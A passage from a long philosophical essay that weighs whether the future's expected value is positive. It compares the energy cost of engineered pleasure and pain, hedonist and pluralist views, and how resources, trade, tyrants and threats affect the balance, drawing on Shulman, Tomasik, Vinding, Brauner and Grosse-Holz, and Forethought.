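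There may also have been no selection pressure to keep pain moderate. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Hedonic asymmetries* points out that if strong and extreme pain make an animal avoid fire equally well, selection doesn't favor the milder of the two, and extreme pain may work more reliably. Extreme bliss is more dangerous for animals that have to survive, since an animal absorbed in it might forget to eat.

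These explanations remove a reason to think D is greater than H, but they don't show that the two are equal. Magnus Vinding makes this complaint in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. Shulman says he expects equality "by symmetry," but Vinding finds no argument for that symmetry.

A hedonist can rely on a weaker claim than that H equals D, because the break-even condition uses expected quantities. Suppose H and D are each equally likely to be 1 or 10 in some common unit, independently of each other. They would be equal only half the time, but each has an expected value of 5.5, so a future that used equal resources for good and bad would have an expected value of zero. Shulman therefore needs only the claim that our evidence about pain gives us no reason to expect more from it, per joule, than from pleasure.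 A future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium would then be good in expectation, and Shulman thinks that quite weak benevolence could bring it about.

### What the units are

It is hard to specify what "some common unit" would be. Knutsson (2017) considers a proposal from the literature, the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. An experimenter might be able to count these steps in people, but it is much less clear how to count them in a fish, or what would qualify as one in hardware built to produce as many as possible. Knutsson suspects that if a machine registered vast numbers of tiny steps, we might find the count misleading, because the machine wouldn't seem to suffer especially severely.

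Shulman suggests measuring pain and pleasure by agents' choices and by the number of neurons (or their equivalents) involved. He says the symmetry seems to hold on such measures. Knutsson replies that we can't compare the neurons needed for a unit of pain with those needed for a unit of pleasure until we know what the units are. He also asks how the choices of existing people and animals support a claim about hardware that nobody has built.

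That question is hard for Shulman to answer. If anything, existing choices suggest that pain is stronger than pleasure, since few people would accept a minute of torture in exchange for a minute of any pleasure they know. Shulman discounts such preferences because evolution produced them, so he can't easily count the same creatures' choices as evidence for symmetry.

One participant in the EA Forum discussion *What are the best arguments for an exclusively hedonistic view of value?* argues that correct exchange rates exist, even though our brains can't identify them precisely. In return for ten minutes of delicious food, one person might accept five minutes with a speck of dust in the eye, and another only 30 seconds. Their answers differ by a factor of ten, but they may be thinking of different memories, and the speck may hurt one of them more. This is a reasonable defense against the charge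 that the comparison is meaningless, but it is less useful for finding the exchange rate. Averaging many people's answers would remove random errors, but not a bias they all share because of evolution.

Asking an evaluator which gambles she would accept avoids the problem of the missing unit, but her answer is partly a moral judgment. Two evaluators who agreed about everything the hardware did could still answer differently, so Shulman's claim, which he presented mainly as one about future technology, would also depend on the evaluator.

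Knutsson also warns against confusing efficiency with intensity. H and D are rates, like miles per hour. The most efficient hardware might produce mild pleasure in a thousand minds rather than intense pleasure in one, so someone could accept that H equals D and still think the worst pain is far more intense than the best pleasure.

The difference matters if, as Mathison's test with torture suggested, the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity while the value of pleasure doesn't. Someone making dolorium would then concentrate the energy on a few minds in extreme agony, while someone making hedonium would gain nothing by concentrating it. Shulman's symmetry therefore has to hold for how value depends on intensity, as well as for what the hardware can do.

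Knutsson's objection about the cost of creating the hardware matters much less if one kind of machine could produce either pain or pleasure. That possibility depends on how much the two feelings have in common.

### Can suffering change sign?

Tomasik explores this in a dialogue between a defender of symmetry and a skeptic. He first breaks suffering into components: detecting a stimulus, judging it to be bad, learning to avoid it, releasing hormones, forming memories, thinking "This is awful!" and planning how to make it stop. The defender claims that reversing the sign of most of these gives a counterpart in happiness. For example, a mind can judge something good instead of bad, learn to repeat it, and plan how to make it continue.

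The skeptic replies that hormones and bodily changes don't have neat opposites. The defender concedes this but doubts that a racing heart contributes more to the badness of suffering than what happens in the brain. The skeptic then argues that avoiding and seeking are different kinds of impulse, and the defender answers that avoiding amounts to "Make it stop" and seeking to "Make it continue." Tomasik gives little evidence about how brains work, but what he gives favors the defender. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, noted that pleasure and pain both narrow attention, guide learning and push other goals aside, which suggests that they share some mechanisms.

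The skeptic's best objection concerns where bad ends and good begins. Consider a simple learning program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.3 is a small pain and a reward of 0.7 is an equal pleasure. But nothing in the program marks 0.5 as neutral. Over a fixed number of steps, adding the same amount to every reward or subtracting it wouldn't change which actions the program preferred, so we could put the neutral point anywhere:

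| Neutral point | Step with a reward of 0.3 | Step with a reward of 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1 |

The cost ratio also depends on where the neutral point is set. If every step takes the same energy and the neutral point is z, the best step has a value of 1 − z and the worst has a disvalue of z, so the ratio is z/(1 − z). It is 1 when z is 0.5 and 9 when z is 0.9. When z is 1, no step is good, so there is no finite ratio. Reversing the sign of every signal in a suffering mind produces equally great pleasure only if the scale extends as far above neutral as below it.

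Hedonists can answer that conscious minds have a neutral point even if this program doesn't. Leaving aside any later effects, most people would rather skip an hour of dental drilling than live through it, and would rather hear a favorite song than skip it. An experience is neutral if we'd be indifferent between having it and skipping it. This test locates the neutral point for creatures who can make the comparison. It doesn't establish how far above that point a designed mind could go, but nobody has identified a limit that applies only to pleasure.

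Tomasik himself thinks it plausible that a mind could meaningfully report a pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. The report would have to reflect what was happening in the mind, since a programmer can make any computer print that its experience was worth being tortured for. He concludes that many but not all components of suffering have counterparts in happiness. Yet he believes that no amount of happiness can make up for someone being burned alive, so his disagreement with Shulman is much more about moral weight than about energy.

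### Vinding's answer to the evolutionary explanation

The evolutionary explanation is also a problem for views like Tomasik's. If evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, people may find it obvious that agony outweighs bliss because they can't imagine a pleasure as intense as the pain. In a comment under his post, Shulman predicted that someone who had felt both extremes would be less inclined to give suffering more weight than happiness.

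Vinding accepts much of the account of death and mating. He considers the objection that a powerful man with dozens of children gains more than a dead man loses, but points out that such success takes repeated effort, whereas death is a single event. He questions whether pleasure is the reward for reproductive success. Perhaps cravings drive animals to mate, and mating brings relief. A contented animal would then have no further positive state to reach. Some Epicureans held a similar view, that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

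He also points to people who have experienced unusual pleasures and still don't accept the symmetry. The meditator Roger Thisdell reports intense bliss from meditation, drugs and love, but argues that pleasure doesn't exist as something positive. Such reports deserve some weight because these people have felt more than most of us, but they are a small and unusual group. As Vinding notes, several contemplative traditions teach similar conclusions about pleasure, and their followers' experiences may partly reflect what they were taught to expect.

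Few of us have come close to the worst possible suffering either, so limited experience may lead us to underestimate suffering as well as pleasure. Evolution may also have biased us in favor of symmetry. Vinding cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks that we have an "existence bias" that makes us favor staying alive almost no matter what. This bias would make us reluctant to conclude that no pleasure makes up for the pains of living. But it would presumably have less effect when we directly compare an hour of pain with an hour of pleasure that nobody needs in order to survive.

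Vinding also argues that competition could keep suffering more intense than pleasure in the future. This argument concerns minds that feel pain because it motivates them. It gives us a reason to worry about suffering as a by-product, but it doesn't show that a designer could get more agony from a joule.

Vinding's sharpest criticism concerns Shulman's claim that great pains combined with more intense pleasures could be "satisfying on balance." Vinding asks whom they would satisfy. Someone in unbearable agony may say that nothing could compensate her. Calling the total satisfying overrides her judgment, whereas leaving bliss uncreated doesn't override anyone's judgment.

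Tomasik also sides with the person in agony, but he describes a case that weakens the argument. A person in ecstasy might agree to any amount of later suffering to make the ecstasy last a little longer. If a person in agony can veto every trade, a person in ecstasy could by the same reasoning approve every trade, and the two judgments conflict. Tomasik gives the veto to the person in agony because his emotions and intuitions favor it, and he doesn't claim to have a neutral argument. Anyone who shares his intuition has a suffering-focused view. Hedonists who don't share it can treat both judgments as distortions produced by extreme feeling.

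A few people have claimed that the same amount of energy can produce more pain than pleasure. Anthis (2018), in *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment*, guesses that the dolorium or dystopia that 100 joules could create is far larger in absolute moral value than the hedonium or utopia. His view draws partly on the capacities for happiness and suffering that animals have evolved, which Shulman's explanation covers. He also mentions that corporations seem to care more about downsides than upsides, perhaps because destroying things is generally easier than creating them. That may be true of buildings and reputations, but a machine for producing agony would also have to be created. His last reason is a guess about what planets optimized for happiness and for suffering would look like, and he admits that his disagreements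 with optimists mostly come down to intuition.

A hedonist can't prove that hedonium and dolorium take exactly the same amount of energy. It wouldn't be surprising if either took two or three times as much as the other, given how little anyone knows about designed minds. But the arguments that hedonium takes far more depend on facts about evolved animals, on giving suffering extra weight, or on denying that anything is better than contentment. Someone who rejects all three has no good reason to expect such a large difference.

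### What pluralists can borrow

Pluralists can use part of this reply, because they can fall back on simple pleasure. If a pluralist thinks a simple pleasure exactly offsets an equally intense simple pain, and the two take the same energy to produce, her cost ratio can't exceed 1, however many resources friendship and achievement require. Complex goods can only lower the ratio. If they yield five times as much value as simple pleasure for the same energy, it falls to one fifth.

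The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz concedes that this reply has force but thinks complexity still weakens the case for optimism. It would if future people valued complex goods and never used the fallback.

A thought experiment from Tomasik can test whether a pluralist really accepts the exchange. She is alone in a room with a button that will create one person in torment and two others in bliss of about the same intensity, and she will be unable to help the one in torment. If simple pleasure offsets simple pain one for one, she should press the button, because the result is one unit better than nothing. If she refuses because of the value of the outcome, she counts each unit of bliss as less than half a unit of torment. That puts the ceiling on her cost ratio above 2, unless she finds a source of value that takes fewer resources to produce. Tomasik finds it obvious that she shouldn't press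 the button and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he hadn't surveyed anyone.

She might also refuse because it seems unfair that one person should suffer while two others enjoy themselves, or because pressing the button makes her responsible for the torment. We could remove the unfairness by replacing the three people with one who alternates between an hour of torment and two hours of bliss. To remove the difference between acting and not acting, we could imagine that this person already exists and that the button makes them vanish. Someone who would still rather have no such lives at all doesn't accept that bliss offsets torment one for one.

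A pluralist who accepts this would have to accept that an entire universe of bliss, in which nobody knows anything or loves anybody, would be as good as a universe of equally intense agony is bad. Most people think the universe of agony would be worse than any catastrophe in history. The pluralist would have to call the universe of bliss a correspondingly great success, although Moore thought pleasure alone was at most a slight good. She would also have to give up the idea, familiar from the puzzle about lopsided lives, that bliss without other goods can't amount to much.

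The hedonist may also have to accept that, if complex lives yield 0.05 units of value per unit of resources and simple pleasure yields 1, turning a civilization of scientists, parents and friends into hedonium would multiply its value by 20. She can say that doing this to people without their consent would be wrong, but not that the outcome would be worse. Even in an empty galaxy, where nobody's consent is needed, she would have to prefer creating hedonium to creating such a civilization.

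A pluralist can give a weaker version of this reply while conceding less to hedonism. If she gives simple pleasure half weight, she needs to claim only that the universe of bliss is half as good as the universe of agony is bad, but the ceiling on her cost ratio rises to 2. No one can consistently say that mindless bliss is nearly worthless and also rely on it to offset agony.

### Explaining away the value of pleasure

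Hedonists avoid this problem because they don't think friendship and knowledge have any value of their own. They also have an explanation for why so many people disagree. Knowing which plants are poisonous saves us from pain, and friends give us help and enjoyable company. We learn to admire knowledge and friendship without thinking about what they lead to, and so mistake very reliable means for ends.

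The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz asks why hedonists don't explain away the value of pleasure in the same way. Eating relieves hunger, company relieves loneliness, and music relieves boredom. When people accept some pain for the sake of something good, that thing often prevents or distracts them from other suffering. Perhaps pleasure seems good in itself only because it often accompanies relief. Hedonists already believe that most people are wrong about the value of friendship, so they can't defend the value of pleasure just by saying that most people believe in it.

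If the critic's explanation is correct, the neutral point lies at the top of the scale. H is then zero, and no amount of hedonium can offset even a small amount of dolorium, so a hedonist who dismissed friendship to avoid a cost ratio of 20 would have no finite ratio.

The challenge is especially serious for hedonium, because nobody exists yet who would miss it. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Against negative utilitarianism* admits to acting as though pleasure can outweigh a pinprick, but notes that someone who already exists would suffer from missing certain pleasures. The participant is much less sure that creating new pleasure, which satisfies no existing craving, could outweigh a pinprick. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* describes related views on which creating a new preference and then satisfying it doesn't make the world better. Tomasik compares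 creating happy beings to creating beings who want paper clips. Those beings would be glad if we filled the universe with paper clips, but this gives us no reason to create them.

The best answer begins with pleasures that don't relieve any obvious discomfort. A man walking home, neither bored nor unhappy, smells jasmine from a garden he didn't know was there, and enjoys it. He wasn't craving the smell, and he wouldn't have missed it. A defender of the relief view can say he must have had some slight tension he hadn't noticed. But if she says this about every such case, she is assuming the view she is defending.

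Some hedonists also hold that we know the value of pleasure directly, by feeling it, just as we know that pain is bad by being in pain. They don't have to infer that pleasure is good from the fact that people want it. An account of why pleasure evolved, or of how often it comes with relief, explains why we seek it but doesn't explain away how it feels. By contrast, someone who is deceived about a friend may feel exactly as she would if the friendship were real, so she can't find the separate value of friendship in the feeling. Our belief in that value rests on judgments about cases, which are easier to explain away.

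This also answers the comparison with paper clips. Bliss feels good by definition, whereas a being that wants paper clips may feel nothing when it gets them. The skip test gives the same result. If the man would have been perfectly content without the jasmine, the relief view implies that its smell, however lovely, adds nothing. He should then be indifferent between living through that minute and an equally contented one without the jasmine, but most people would choose the minute with it.

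The answer gives pleasure a better claim to value than the critic allows, but it relies on introspection, and introspective reports conflict. Thisdell has looked for something positive in his own bliss and says he found nothing. A hedonist has to believe that Thisdell is mistaken or is describing a different kind of state. Anyone who examines her own happiest moments and finds only the absence of trouble has no reason to accept the hedonist's answer, and for her a galaxy of hedonium would not compensate for any suffering.

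## The reply that those who aim at good will control more resources

A pluralist who thinks mindless bliss is nearly worthless can't use hedonium to keep her cost ratio down, but she may not need a low ratio. If her ratio is 20, the future has a negative total only if people deliberately use less than 20 times as many resources for good as for bad. Many people try to make the world better, and hardly anyone wants to fill it with agony, so the resource ratio could be far above 20. She can accept every premise of the complexity argument, and grant that good needs more than an equal share of resources, while expecting good to receive much more than the required share.

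### Why few people aim at the bad

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this reply in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He thinks the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even if that effort is a small part of everything people do. He also expects altruistic values to become much more influential.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Christiano argues that Darwinian competition need not weed out altruists, because selection favors patience rather than selfishness. An altruist who plans for the long term needs power to do good later, so she has reason to survive, gather resources and join with others to contain ruthless rivals. Shulman adds that in a race to settle space, agents who want to create value would be only slightly slower than agents who care about nothing but expanding.

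Patience can make a group much richer over time. If two groups start out equally rich, but the patient group's wealth grows by 3% a year and the other's by 1%, the patient group will be about 360 times as rich after 300 years. But it gets this advantage whatever it is saving for. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz points out that a sadist could care about the distant future too, and that a dictator who could extend his own life would have selfish reasons to plan for it. Selection for patience raises the resource ratio only if patient people are kinder than average. Forethought also warns that people might make the most important decisions before patient groups have had time to build up their advantage.

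William MacAskill's version of this reply, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, is that people sometimes do good things because they are good, but rarely do bad things because they are bad. A mugger who breaks his victim's arm usually wants her wallet, and would have been happy to get it without a struggle. Someone who pays for another person's operation usually wants that person to recover. This argument gives us reason to expect more good than bad, but not that people will achieve most of the good they could. Forethought reports that in the book MacAskill put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

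Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most general version. They compare what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection. The two are parallel if future agents value exactly what we would, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would disvalue, and orthogonal if they care about things that are neutral to us and are indifferent to the things we care about. Suppose that on reflection we would want some class of beings to be free. Future agents might easily not care about those beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree. Because the range of possible preferences is vast, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that values which drift away from ours will almost always end up orthogonal to ours.

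There are so many possible sets of preferences that exact opposition is rare, but exact agreement is just as rare. We can represent a set of preferences as a direction in a space with one dimension for each thing an agent might care about. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full opposition, usually lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and is negative as often as it is positive. So the number of possible preferences gives us no reason to expect more agreement than opposition. Such a reason has to come from some connection between future agents and us, such as a common origin or good arguments that would persuade both.

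Brauner and Grosse-Holz do offer such reasons. They expect future agents to be more intelligent, know more and have much more time for moral reflection. They also think most people today would prefer humans and animals to be happy, other things equal, while few have a general preference for suffering. They attribute most of the suffering that humans cause to indifference or laziness. These are better reasons than the size of the space, and they support a resource ratio above 1, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is 5 or 5 million.

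The complexity argument also weakens the claim that opposition is rare. If the good is a complex combination of many things, its exact opposite would be complex too, and hardly anyone would want it. But if agony alone is enough for great disvalue, a person can aim at something very bad without wanting that exact opposite. He only has to want his enemies to suffer as much as possible, which is not an unusual wish.

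### Forty to one and ten to one

The figure of 40 to 1 comes from a footnote in which Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate how much suffering future people might relieve elsewhere in the universe. They call their inputs "wild guesses." They assume a 20% chance that the universe turns out to be full of beings or things we care about, and that if it is, 25% of altruistic resources will go toward reducing the disvalue that already exists. They also assume that agents will, in expectation, use 40 times as many resources on preferences parallel to ours as on anti-parallel ones. Most resources could still go to things neutral to us.

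There are then 40 altruistic units of resources for every unit that creates disvalue, and an expected 5% of them (20% of 25%), or 2 units, relieve disvalue. If a unit relieves as much disvalue as a unit can create, people would relieve twice as much as they create. At a ratio of 20 to 1, they would relieve as much as they create. The critic accepts every other step but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. Then at most half a unit relieves disvalue for every unit that creates it, which reverses the conclusion.

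Neither figure is based on a measurement. The critic's main reason for the lower one is that the agents who spread most successfully will probably want more life to exist, and will increase suffering as a by-product. That is a reason for pessimism about the future, but it doesn't show that many agents will deliberately use resources for bad, which is all that the resource ratio measures.

We can still use the two guesses to see how much the disagreement matters. Counting in multiples of H, the net value for each unit of resources used for bad is:

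| Cost ratio | Net value if 40 units go to good | Net value if 10 units go to good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +39 | +9 |
| 10 | +30 | 0 |
| 100 | −60 | −90 |
| 1,000,000 | −999,960 | −999,990 |

The disagreement between 10 and 40 affects whether the total is positive or negative only if the cost ratio is between those figures. A hedonist with a cost ratio of 1 can accept the critic's figure of 10 and remain an optimist, while a pluralist with a cost ratio of 100 can accept 40 and still expect the future to be worse than nothing.

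But the ratio could be far higher than 40, even in the millions if future people come to regard creating agony the way most people now regard cannibalism. How selfish people are in general doesn't affect the ratio, because resources that people spend on themselves don't count on either side. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would return annually at 5%. If future people devoted 6% of their resources to good and one part in 100,000 to bad, the ratio would be 6,000. To defend a cost ratio of 100, an optimist therefore needs to show that deliberate harm will be very rare, but doesn't need to show that people will be very generous.

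### Aiming at different goods

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figure of 40 covers only resources that go toward what we would want on reflection. Counting everyone with good intentions would be the wrong way to estimate such a figure, because they can want very different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist might be delighted with it, while someone who also values knowledge and friendship might think it had lost almost everything of value.

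For the earlier pluralist with a cost ratio of 20, a unit of resources produces 0.05 units of value if used for complex lives, 0.01 if used for simple pleasure, and 1 unit of disvalue if used for agony. If well-meaning people use 40 units for every unit that goes to agony, and all 40 go to complex lives, the net value is plus 1. But if hedonists control 30 of the 40 and make hedonium, the hedonium is worth 0.3 and the complex lives 0.5. The total is 0.8, which 16 units used for complex lives would also have produced, and the net value is minus 0.2.

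Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many small disagreements could have the same effect as one large one. In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product of five factors is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future that is better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one that is better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. If the factors were happiness, freedom and variety, for example, a world of happy and free people who were all copies of one another would score badly.

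At the expected score, 40 well-meant units would produce as much value as 1.25 units used perfectly, barely enough to offset one unit of agony at a cost ratio of 1. But the model describes what we might expect without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, and the reply is about people who do make an effort. If they could raise the average of each factor to 0.9, the expected product would be about 0.59, and the 40 units would produce as much value as about 24 used perfectly. That would be enough to offset one unit of agony at a cost ratio of 20 but not at 40.

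The same model suggests that people who aim at agony will usually do better by their own standard than people who aim at a complex good, because they don't need freedom, variety and friendship all to go well at once. They might misjudge which minds can suffer, or how intensely, but hedonists face equivalent problems with pleasure.

### Whether people will converge on the good

If people will come to agree on what is good, their present disagreements matter much less, but Forethought considers several reasons to expect this and finds them weak. People with different values already agree that health and wealth are important, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy and rich, a hedonist and someone who values achievement will want different things. Forethought also thinks moral reflection has barely begun, so people may agree now only because they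 haven't reflected much. Their values could diverge with further reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot in any direction will still be close together after ten meters but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Whether people's moral views will converge again may depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, people who reason well could discover them. But Forethought thinks the truth might seem so strange to most people that they would have little desire to act on it, and that some would choose not to learn it. If there are no such truths, each person can only work out what follows from their own values. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about what pleasure is and which physical systems produce the most of it. One could then fill a galaxy with what he considered hedonium and achieve almost nothing by the other's standard.

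Disagreement about what is good is a problem for hedonists as well as pluralists, but pluralists have more to disagree about. They also have to settle how much friendship is worth compared with knowledge, whether each has diminishing returns, and how different lives should be from one another. The longer two descriptions of the good are, the more ways they can differ. A longer description needn't make good take more energy to produce, but it can reduce how much of other people's effort a pluralist can count as producing good.

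She can avoid some of this by being less particular. If she would value another pluralist's utopia at 80% of her own, most resources used for complex goods go toward something she values highly, even if nobody shares her exact views. If her goods are conjunctive, she can hardly value another utopia that much when it lacks a component. But two pluralists could agree on every component and differ only over the proportions, and each might then value the other's utopia highly.

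### Trading toward the good

People who never agree may still be able to trade. In an example from Forethought, most people want an ordinary sort of utopia, which they can have within the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. Trade can work even if one group is much smaller. Similarly, a collector who cares intensely about Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait might acquire most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth.

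This works because the groups value different things. Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade when both groups want as many resources as possible and value each additional galaxy as much as the last, since neither would give up a galaxy without getting at least as much value in return. Similar views can even make trade harder. Two people who care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

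They could still agree to make a "hybrid good," something that both value. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, which could satisfy hedonists as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. A pluralist who thinks that pleasure and wisdom are worth little apart might prefer such a society to what she could make on her own.

The complexity argument gives hedonists a reason to refuse to pool resources with pluralists. Suppose a hedonist and a pluralist each control 20 units of resources, and a mind that is both blissful and wise takes 20 times the resources of one that is equally blissful but knows nothing. If the hedonist uses his 20 units for hedonium, he gets 20 units of value by his standard. If they pool all 40 units to make wise and blissful minds, he gets only 2. He would agree to pool only if wise and blissful minds took less than twice the resources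 of hedonium. The more resources complex goods require, the less likely people who value simple goods are to contribute resources to them.

By the same reasoning, trade is more promising when one side has to give up little. Many people might not care whether the digital minds that work for them are happy. Forethought argues that if making those minds happy would hardly reduce how much work they do, a minority that does care could pay the majority to do it. So trade is probably better at removing suffering that nobody wants than at getting hedonists and pluralists to build each other's utopias.

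### Suffering as a by-product

The table of net values assumes that by-products are small enough to ignore. But people often cause terrible suffering without aiming at it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, where people want meat and don't care enough about what happens to the animals. The critic adds that it would have been badly wrong to predict in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause. A farmer who keeps hens in small cages doesn't want them to suffer, and neither do the people who eat the eggs, so a resource ratio that counts only deliberate harm omits the hens' suffering.

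Suppose that for each unit of resources used for agony, 40 go to good and 10,000 to other purposes. At a cost ratio of 20, each unit of dolorium takes 20 units of good to offset, so the total is plus 20 before counting by-products. If each of the 10,000 units also causes, on balance, one ten-thousandth as much suffering as a unit of dolorium, together they add the disvalue of one more unit of dolorium, and the total falls to zero. If each causes a thousandth as much, together they add the disvalue of 10 units, and the total is minus 180.

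By-products might also be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say it is unclear whether designed minds would be happy or unhappy by default, since we have experience only of animals shaped by evolution. They expect that people with even a little concern for such minds would prefer them to be happy. Keeping them happy would be harder if suffering made them much better at their tasks, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people could avoid most of the suffering without losing most of the productivity.

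A pluralist who discounts simple pleasure has less reason to be reassured. Suppose half of all digital workers are mildly happy, the other half are equally unhappy, and none have friends or care about their work. A hedonist with no special concern for suffering would say the happiness and unhappiness cancel out. But a pluralist who gives simple pleasure one hundredth of the weight a hedonist does, and simple pain full weight, would say the happiness offsets only 1% of the unhappiness. For by-products to be good by her standard, the workers would need some complex goods in their lives, which people who care only about productivity have little reason to provide.

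It might not take many altruists to improve this situation. In the first example above, people could offset the by-products by using another 20 units to create good. But if they could halve the suffering for less than 10 units, perhaps by redesigning the workers, that would be a better use of resources. A high cost ratio makes preventing suffering more valuable relative to creating good. If people who aim at good understand this, they will put fewer resources into utopias but prevent more of the harm that makes the total negative.

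### Sadists and tyrants

Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some people have sadistic, hateful or vengeful preferences, but they expect the majority to keep these in check. If 5% of a society wanted to make some powerless group suffer and the other 95% wanted to prevent it, the majority could outlaw the cruelty, and fewer than 5% of people would then carry it out. Laws forbid hurting people much more often than they forbid helping them, so as long as most people are decent, resources should be tilted toward good even more than preferences are.

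This protection depends on the majority keeping its power. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ruler takes control of everything and uses it all to produce agony, and a 99% chance that people use the same amount of resources for good. The expected ratio of resources used for good to resources used for agony is then 99, however kind people are in the other futures. At a cost ratio of 100, the expected total is slightly negative. At a cost ratio of a million, the chance of such a ruler would have to be below about one in a million for the expected total to be positive.

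No actual tyrant has behaved like this. Cruel rulers have mostly wanted obedience, glory or revenge, and have spent far more on armies and palaces than on torture. A tyrant who tortures a few people to frighten the rest needs the rest to know about it, so he would gain nothing from producing dolorium in an empty galaxy. Suppose instead that the ruler would use 1% of his resources for agony, and that people in the other futures would use 6% of theirs for good. The expected ratio of resources used for good to those used for agony would be (0.99 × 0.06) / (0.01 × 0.01), or 594, which is well above a cost ratio of 100 but far below a million.

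These inputs are invented, but the example shows why average kindness is a poor guide. Since the formula uses expected resources, a small chance of a very cruel future can matter more than the many futures in which people treat each other well. Forethought gives another reason to worry about concentrated power: the fewer people hold it, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values. For someone who believes the good is complex, even a well-meaning dictator would probably be a danger.

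### Threats

People can also produce agony on purpose without wanting it for its own sake. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, she has deliberately used resources to make animals suffer, although she has nothing against them.

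Forethought argues that even a small number of executed threats could remove most of the value of the future, either because bads weigh more heavily than goods or because they take fewer resources to create. Suppose executed threats use 1% of all resources as badly as possible, and the rest goes to good. At a cost ratio of 1, the future loses only 2% of its possible value. At a cost ratio of 100, its value is 99 minus 100, slightly below zero. Threats that succeed also do damage. Forethought suggests that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

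In the comments under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Hedonic Treader wrote that threats make hedonium and dolorium rise together. If that is right, recruiting more altruists can't raise the resource ratio indefinitely. Suppose that rivals always use one unit of resources to carry out threats for every 50 units that altruists use for good. The ratio would then be 50 whether the altruists controlled one galaxy or a billion. If creating good took 100 times the resources needed to create an equal amount of suffering, each additional altruist would make the future worse.

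Another commenter replied by asking whether threats of "supertorture" would be more common than promises of "super-pleasure." A rival who wants something from a hedonist could offer to create bliss instead of threatening to create agony. The rival would have to create the bliss if the hedonist accepted the offer, but would create the agony only if the hedonist refused the demand. If threats and promises were equally common, and people usually gave in to the threats and accepted the promises, there would be much more hedonium than dolorium.

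But it is hard to see how a rival could profit from such a promise. Suppose she wants 10 units of resources from an altruist, who could use them to create 10 units of value. He would gain from the exchange only if she created more than 10 units of value in return. If she is no better at creating value than he is, this would take more than 10 units of resources, so she would lose more than she gained. She could profit only if she had something he wanted that took few resources to provide, such as better treatment for the minds that work for her.

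A threat doesn't have this problem, and a high cost ratio makes it more attractive. At a cost ratio of 1, she has to threaten him with at least 10 units' worth of agony to make handing over 10 units seem the lesser evil. If she always carries out her threats when he refuses, she will either gain 10 units or lose 10, so the threat is worth making only if he gives in more than half the time. At a cost ratio of 100, 0.1 units' worth of agony is just as bad by his standard. She will then either gain 10 units or lose 0.1, so the threat is worth making even if he gives in just 1% of the time. Someone who argues that those who aim at good will control more resources therefore can't treat the resource ratio as independent of the cost ratio, because more threats are worth making when agony takes fewer resources.

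Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources, because uncooperative behavior leaves everyone worse off. Rivals would also have no reason to threaten an altruist they knew would never give in. However, the enforceable contracts that make moral trade easier might also let a rival commit to carrying out a threat. Laws could forbid this, but Forethought notes that existing blackmail laws don't cover every threat that destroys value, and is unsure whether groups with different values could agree on laws that did. It also says that it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that little has been published about them, partly because spreading the idea could make them more common.

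The share of threats that people carry out could therefore matter more than how many resources altruists control. Suppose altruists use 10,000 units for good, and each unit used to carry out a threat offsets 100 of them. If rivals use one unit on threats for every 50 used for good, they use 200, and the net value is 10,000 − 20,000 = −10,000. If better laws reduced this to one unit for every 200, rivals would use 50, and the net value would be 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000.

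## Diminishing value, uncertainty between theories, and priorities

Altruists can make up for threats and cruelty by using more resources for good, but this works indefinitely only if the billionth good life adds as much value as the first. The break-even condition assumes this by multiplying all the resources used for good by the same H, but many people doubt the assumption. If each further good life adds less value than the one before, while each further life of agony is as bad as the first, a civilization's total value can be negative simply because it is large.

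### Good lives that add less and less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that adding people has more value when few exist than when many do. According to *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, his principle works like total well-being in small populations and like average well-being in large ones. It was an early response to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

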